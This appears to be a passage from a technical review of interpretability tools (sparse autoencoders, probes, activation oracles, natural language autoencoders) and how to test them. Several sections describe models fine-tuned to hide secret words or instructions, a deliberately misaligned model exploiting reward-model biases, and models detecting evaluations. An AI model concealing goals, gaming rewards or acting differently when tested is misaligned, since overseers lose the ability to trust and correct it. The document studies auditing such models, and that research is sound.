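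When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variation in the hidden states but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as recovered if a learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9%. The main difference is that TopK limits the number of active features in every state, while BatchTopK limits only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit left less room for alternative solutions.

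In a second test, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so a low error is especially weak evidence that they were recovered. This matters when looking for signs of rare behavior, such as deception.

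### Sparse features as a tight constraint on probes

If a dictionary contains the concepts a network uses, a probe limited to a few of its features should need less data and be harder to mislead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes/no datasets with Gemma-2-9B. They passed each hidden state through an existing sparse autoencoder, chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them. This is similar to choosing individual neurons for a sparse probe, but with between 16,000 and a million candidates, depending on the dictionary.

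The ordinary methods were logistic regression on the whole hidden state, logistic regression on its main directions of variation, nearest neighbors, decision trees and an MLP. In most comparisons, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best method for each dataset on validation data, with and without the sparse probes among the candidates, and compared the AUROC on test data. This avoids crediting sparse probes for datasets on which they won by luck. With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions gave these results:

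| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Effect of sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | Best method, with and without sparse probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" | Best method, with and without sparse probes | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of labels flipped | 128-feature probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
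| Shifted data | 8 datasets with changed test examples | Sparse probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The tight constraint did not help on average, even with scarce or noisy labels, where it was most likely to help. Probes did better when the constraint was looser, with 128 features instead of 16 and with dictionaries that allowed more active features per hidden state. The size of the dictionary made little difference.

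One of the shifted datasets suggests why. The probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and a single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It was too narrow, like the "guitar" feature in a probe for string instruments. They also asked a language model to remove features that looked irrelevant to the task. On this dataset and one other, that raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it, so spurious features were not the main problem.

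Sparse features seemed to help in one case, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and when it did, the labels often turned out to be wrong. On sentences that three language models judged to be mislabelled, this single feature was more accurate than the 128-feature probe, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But all three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels overall, so the single feature must have done somewhat worse on the other sentences. Logistic regression could also identify wrong labels.

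An earlier report from Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for probes on sparse features, using one dataset and each feature's highest activation across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues could not replicate this advantage. In their tests, sparse probes beat ordinary last-token probes in 2.2% of cases when both used only the last token, and in 19.6% when the sparse probes used every token. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary methods included an attention probe, which also uses every token, so much of the apparent benefit had come from using more of the text.

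Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a dictionary of a network's true features might improve probes only slightly. Their results are therefore more useful for choosing a probe than for judging whether sparse autoencoders find real features. When a property has labels, an ordinary regularized probe is the better default, and a sparse probe is worth adding mainly to see which features it selects.

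### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how readable its features are. A language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic development". A language model then tries to identify, using the explanation, which marked words in other texts activate the feature. If it succeeds, the feature gets a high score.

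Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

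Trained and random networks had similar readability scores in many settings, particularly for the larger models, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar too, but the features were different. In the random networks, a typical feature responded to a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". Such a feature is easy to explain, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned. A random network still gives each token a consistent hidden state, and Heap and colleagues show that multiplying sparse data by a matrix preserves its sparse structure.

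The spread of each feature's activity over different tokens distinguished trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, this spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens yet were still easy to explain. Random networks had almost no such features, a difference that an average readability score does not show.

Readability was also a poor guide for choosing sparsity and dictionary size. On Pythia-1B, a sparse autoencoder with only four active features and a dictionary twice the length of the hidden state reconstructed the states much less accurately than the standard one, but its features were about as readable.

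Heap and colleagues' result means that a readability score should be compared with an untrained-network baseline, just as a probe's accuracy should. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks.

### Random features in trained networks

Korznikov and colleagues reversed this test by keeping the trained network and randomizing part of the sparse autoencoder. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change each direction, but its cosine similarity to its starting value had to stay at or above 0.8. In a third, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each feature became active and the direction it added to the reconstruction.

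They compared these baselines with fully trained sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. The summary scores were close on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is strong evidence that high scores on these measures don't show that a dictionary is good. It is weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from training, because each baseline still learns a good deal. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still turn by 37°, which is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 to a feature that was originally at right angles to it. With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn which inputs should activate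 each feature, and probing depends only on those activations. Even random features are computed from the hidden states of a trained network, and with 73,728 of them to choose from on Gemma-2-2B, a probe can select the few that happen to predict the label.

Saurez and colleagues are more favorable, reporting that sparse autoencoders trained without class labels find features that align with the directions of tokens naming the classes, such as "France". They argue that both methods have reached the same structure. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a fixed random direction would almost never align with a given token's direction, so this test can detect learning that the standard measures miss. But a feature that responds only to the word "France" might also align with that token's direction, and Heap and colleagues found such single-token features in random networks. Stronger evidence would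 be a feature that also responds to "the country of the Eiffel Tower" in the trained network but not in a random copy.

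## Reading hidden states with a language model

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, and someone has to work out what each one means. A language-model decoder avoids that step by taking hidden states from the model under study, called the target model, and describing them or answering questions about them in ordinary sentences.

A decoder is also the least constrained probe in use. A linear probe for a yes/no property of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters and no pretraining. A decoder built from the same model has about 8 billion parameters, which already encode grammar, geography and which names are common in which countries. It may therefore be able to solve a task itself before any training as a probe, whereas an MLP probe must first learn the task from labelled examples.

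### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced Patchscopes in 2024. A researcher takes a hidden state from the target model, inserts it into a second run on a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and reads the continuation. No training is necessary if both runs use the same model.

In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about hidden states, and fine-tuned a decoder for it. Their training data came from conversations in which an opening instruction gave the assistant a personality or a rule. The researchers knew the instruction, so they knew the answers to the questions they wrote about the hidden states.

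Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider range of tasks and tested them on problems unlike any in the training data. An activation oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. It works in four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the hidden states v₁ to v_K of K tokens at one layer.
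2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, K question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"
3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add the saved vectors to its own hidden states hᵢ at the placeholders: hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ × vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula rescales vᵢ to the length of hᵢ, keeping its direction, and adds the result to hᵢ. If hᵢ is (3, 4), with length 5, and vᵢ is (0, 2), the sum is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle read different layers, or differences between hidden states, without adjustment. It also discards anything the network encodes in the length of vᵢ.

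The oracle is trained on three tasks. The first uses Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, and the second uses yes/no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the third, the oracle receives the hidden states of up to 20 consecutive tokens and predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This task can use any text because it needs no labels, but it also trains the oracle directly to recover text from hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, training on about a million examples took 10 hours on one H100 processor.

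### Results on models with secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In the Taboo task, each of 20 models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Other models conceal what they have learned about the user's gender, or follow an encoded instruction without revealing it. In a fourth task, the oracle has to help identify which kind of bad advice a model was trained to give. It reads the difference between that model's hidden states and the original model's on the same prompt. The oracles' training had included no hidden states from fine-tuned models.

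On Taboo, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On the encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On the bad-advice task, it matched the existing method, with an average score of 2 out of 5.

Methods that only prompt the target model also perform well. One such method begins a message with "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. The oracles matched or beat the best method of this kind on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles' guesses are often wrong, and they report that simple prompting worked well for detecting a model's false statements.

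### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs a question, and an auditor may not know what to ask. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a question by training two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a text description, and the reconstructor produces an estimate ĥ from the description alone. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², as in a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of text in place of the sparse features.

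Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. At this stage they explain 30% to 40% of the variation in the hidden states. The verbalizer then learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same state, and training favors those that lead to the best reconstructions. This raises the figure to between 60% and 80%.

The objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. The two networks could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. The verbalizer does sometimes quote the input, but its descriptions are too short to reproduce a long text in full.

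They also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. It had been trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and had then learned to exploit those biases. A language-model agent using the autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent.

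Some of the descriptions named the Oxford study. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained information about the study. Such a description can still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it is weaker evidence that the hidden state at that token represented the study. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles avoid this problem because they start from the original model, which never learned the secret.

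### Answers that the text already contains

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether decoders reveal anything that we couldn't learn from the target model's input. They call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

They began with a benchmark that earlier work had used to evaluate decoders. For example, the target model reads a text that mentions the United States, and the decoder has to name the country's currency. The baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received the text and the question but no hidden states. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

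| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well as either decoder, even though the scoring favored Patchscopes. Patchscopes produced one output for each layer of the decoder and was scored as correct if any of them contained the answer.

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to rebuild the input text from the hidden states of layer 15. An ordinary Llama model given only this rebuilt text also averaged 0.64 accuracy. The benchmark therefore can't rule out that the LatentQA decoder recovers the text and then answers from memory, though the result doesn't prove that it does. We would also expect this result if different prompts always produce different hidden states, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for the last token of a prompt.

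### Whose knowledge the decoder reports

To separate the target model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a country and a favorite food. They fine-tuned the target model, but not the decoder, on biographies of these people. Then they gave the target model questions about a person and asked the decoder for the attributes.

They made three versions of the data. In one, the attributes fit the names, so a person's country is the one their name suggests. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the last, both the names and the attributes were fantasy words. The accuracies for country were:

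| Data | Text and question only | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Attributes shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder succeeded only where it could predict the answer from the name. On the shuffled data, its answers agreed better with the original attributes, which it would have predicted from the name alone, than with those the target model had learned.

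Li and colleagues next trained the decoder on a set of fantasy facts. Its accuracy averaged 0.24 when the target model had also been trained on the facts and 0.27 when it had not. The similar scores suggest that the decoder's answers depended little on what the target had learned. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful decoder should score zero in the second case, but this is too strict, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, and guessing among ten equally common values is right 10% of the time.

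More varied training may help. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test and found that their oracles were about 14% accurate on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder, and 35% accurate with Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the facts, so they must have read some of them from the hidden states. The target models may also partly explain the low scores. They answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no versions, so their hidden states may not robustly encode the facts.

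### Confabulation

A description can contain useful information and still be mostly wrong in its details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and confabulation separately. They measured usefulness by having a language model answer questions from the description alone. For confabulation, they had another judge split the description into single claims and compare each one with the text the target model had read.

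The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in descriptions from the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Yet a reader with only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. For a text about a man called Di'Jonn Grizzell who performs as Jonn Hart, the description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

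Lek and colleagues also retrained the method on three open models. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing faults rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. In Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. They also found that claims were more often true when they described the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens.

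Training can leave false details in a description because it rewards the description only for helping the reconstructor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from a similar system by Chalnev identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same hidden states better than the decoder did. A description can therefore identify a hidden state without describing it well.

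True information can also go unrewarded. If every hidden state and reconstruction has length 1, the lowest average error any reconstructor can reach is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the hidden states that fit the description. Suppose a state is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do. The lowest average error is 2 with or without the description, so training does not encourage the model to produce it.

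Lek and colleagues propose rewarding descriptions that help recover the hidden state from a noisy copy. Knowing "east or west" does help with that task. On three models, this reward kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of confabulation.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead used a language model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones. This made the descriptions more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague. This reward could also train the verbalizer to describe the text rather than what the network computed from it.

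A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The description of the hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which had not yet appeared in the text. A judge with only the text would call this unsupported, but the model usually went on to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Confabulation rates therefore show how far to trust a description's claims about the text, but are a weaker guide to its claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

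### Whether an oracle's confidence means anything

A confidence score for each answer would help show when a decoder is likely to be wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to produce such a score. They tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on the secret-word task. For each oracle, they combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle, which gave 6,000 samples per method.

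The oracle read the hidden states of the last ten tokens of each prompt. The prompts were the same for every secret word, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time without the hidden states. Every method exceeded 5% on all four oracles.

The table gives the range over the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an oracle with zero error is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. AUROC here measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

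| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

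The confidence score that an oracle writes is useless for judging whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement among sampled answers is a much better guide, and five labelled secret words are enough to choose how random the sampling should be.

Scoring a fixed list of candidates did best and also raised accuracy, which more than doubled on two of the oracles. Most wrong answers in free text named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still had the highest score among the candidates. An oracle's failure to name something is therefore poor evidence that the hidden states lack it. Restricting the answers helps without shrinking the decoder, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates.

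The 6,000 samples per oracle come from only 20 target models, and accuracy differed by a factor of ten or more between words. When Torrielli and colleagues resampled the words to check whether this affected their results, the ranking of the methods almost always stayed the same. Accuracy also depended on the layer: for the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, it was 6% with hidden states from halfway through the network and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through.

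### Blind spots for particular concepts

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle works less well when it is trained on the suspect model itself than when it is trained on the original model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". Then they trained oracles on the hidden states of these copies, with the same questions and answers as for an oracle trained on the original model. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the secret from models that had trained only on the Taboo task and were willing to give hints.

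| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The hidden states came from the target models' responses, which often contained hints, so the oracles may have guessed some words from the text. But all three kinds of oracle read the same hidden states, so hints can't explain the differences between them.

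Which word an oracle missed depended on the model it was trained on. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the oracle's hidden states. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than removing them elsewhere. The oracle apparently had the information but had learned not to output it.

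A plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore the trace of "leaf", since every training example contained it but the correct answer was almost never "leaf". The experiment covers one 8-billion-parameter model and five words. In models trained to refuse questions about the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

### Controls for decoders

A control task with random labels is hard to apply to a decoder, because the decoder learned much of what it can do before it was given any labels. Other controls can still be applied, but each rules out a different explanation.

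A text-only decoder shows whether the hidden states were necessary. It should receive the same text, question and fine-tuning as the real decoder, and answer in the same format. Bazzani and Mossing used this comparison to look for knowledge that a model doesn't report. Qwen3-8B had to determine a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text contained the answers, and a verbalizer could in principle have learned to infer them.

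Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on evaluation awareness, where a model suspects that it is being tested, needs the same control. They read descriptions at 50 tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Claude Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. They also flagged 4% of transcripts of ordinary coding work. But some of the descriptions that led to a flag said only that a problem looked like one from a known benchmark, which a decoder could infer from the problem's wording.

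They also rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. This tended to lower the rate, but it also changed the text. Adding a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's hidden states raised the rate. This shows the verbalizer can detect such a direction when it is present, but doesn't show that the direction was there before it was added.

A researcher can check whether a decoder's answer comes from its own training by giving it hidden states from a different model. The best choice is a model that processed the same text but lacks the property, such as the original model before it was trained on a secret. If the decoder gives the same answer for both models, the answer didn't come from the secret. For the misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a researcher could give the verbalizer hidden states from the model before it was trained on the synthetic documents and see whether the output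 still mentions the Oxford study.

Subtracting the original model's hidden states from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt serves a similar purpose, because it removes much of what both models encode about the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered the secret word from these differences for most of their Taboo models.

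A decoder's failure on an unfamiliar model is hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder on Llama's hidden states, its accuracy on the six kinds of fact averaged 0.08, compared with 0.64 for a Llama decoder. The information was still there, but the Ministral decoder had not learned to use the format. Likewise, a decoder trained on a trained network's hidden states will probably fail on an untrained network's, which proves little. A fairer test is to train a second decoder on the untrained network's hidden states. If it answers as well as the first, it must be working the answers out from the text, since the untrained network has learned nothing.

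Swapping hidden states while keeping the question fixed tests whether the decoder uses them at all. If one Taboo model hides "gold" and another hides "moon", swapping their hidden states on the same prompt should swap the decoder's answers. A decoder that answers "gold" both times is relying on the question or on a default answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses such swaps to check whether its ranking of candidate concepts depends on the hidden state. But if the two hidden states come from different texts, the answer may change only because the texts differ.

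Lek and colleagues applied a similar test to descriptions. They asked who lent the book in "Alice lent Bob a book", and compared the probability of the correct answer given a description of that sentence with its probability given a description of "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that conveys only the topic works equally well for both sentences. During training, the ratio of the first probability to the second rose from between 2 and 3 to between about 3 and 11.

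Leading questions are another reason to run swaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by 10 percentage points in either direction. A question such as "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" also suggests an answer, and a decoder can elaborate on it without support from the hidden state.

The strongest test of whether a decoder reads more than the text is to ask it questions that the text can't answer. Questions about secret words and shuffled biographies qualify if the prompt contains no hints and the decoder has never learned the facts. Correct answers then can't have come from the text or the decoder's own knowledge. But researchers planted these secrets by fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training. To reduce this problem, Karvonen and colleagues made general conversation 90% of the fine-tuning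 data for their Taboo models.

None of these controls shows that the target model uses the information in the decoder's descriptions. Natural language autoencoders allow a direct test, because the reconstructor can turn an edited description back into a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and edited related words to match. They reconstructed hidden states from the original and edited descriptions, then added the difference to the model's hidden state at the end of the first line. About half the time the model changed its rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house".

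In another experiment, the model was told that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave them even when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit included no particular number, so it can't have worked just by making a specific word more likely. But as with Llama 3.1 8B's supposed carry variable, it would take a removal test to show whether the model normally relies on the direction.
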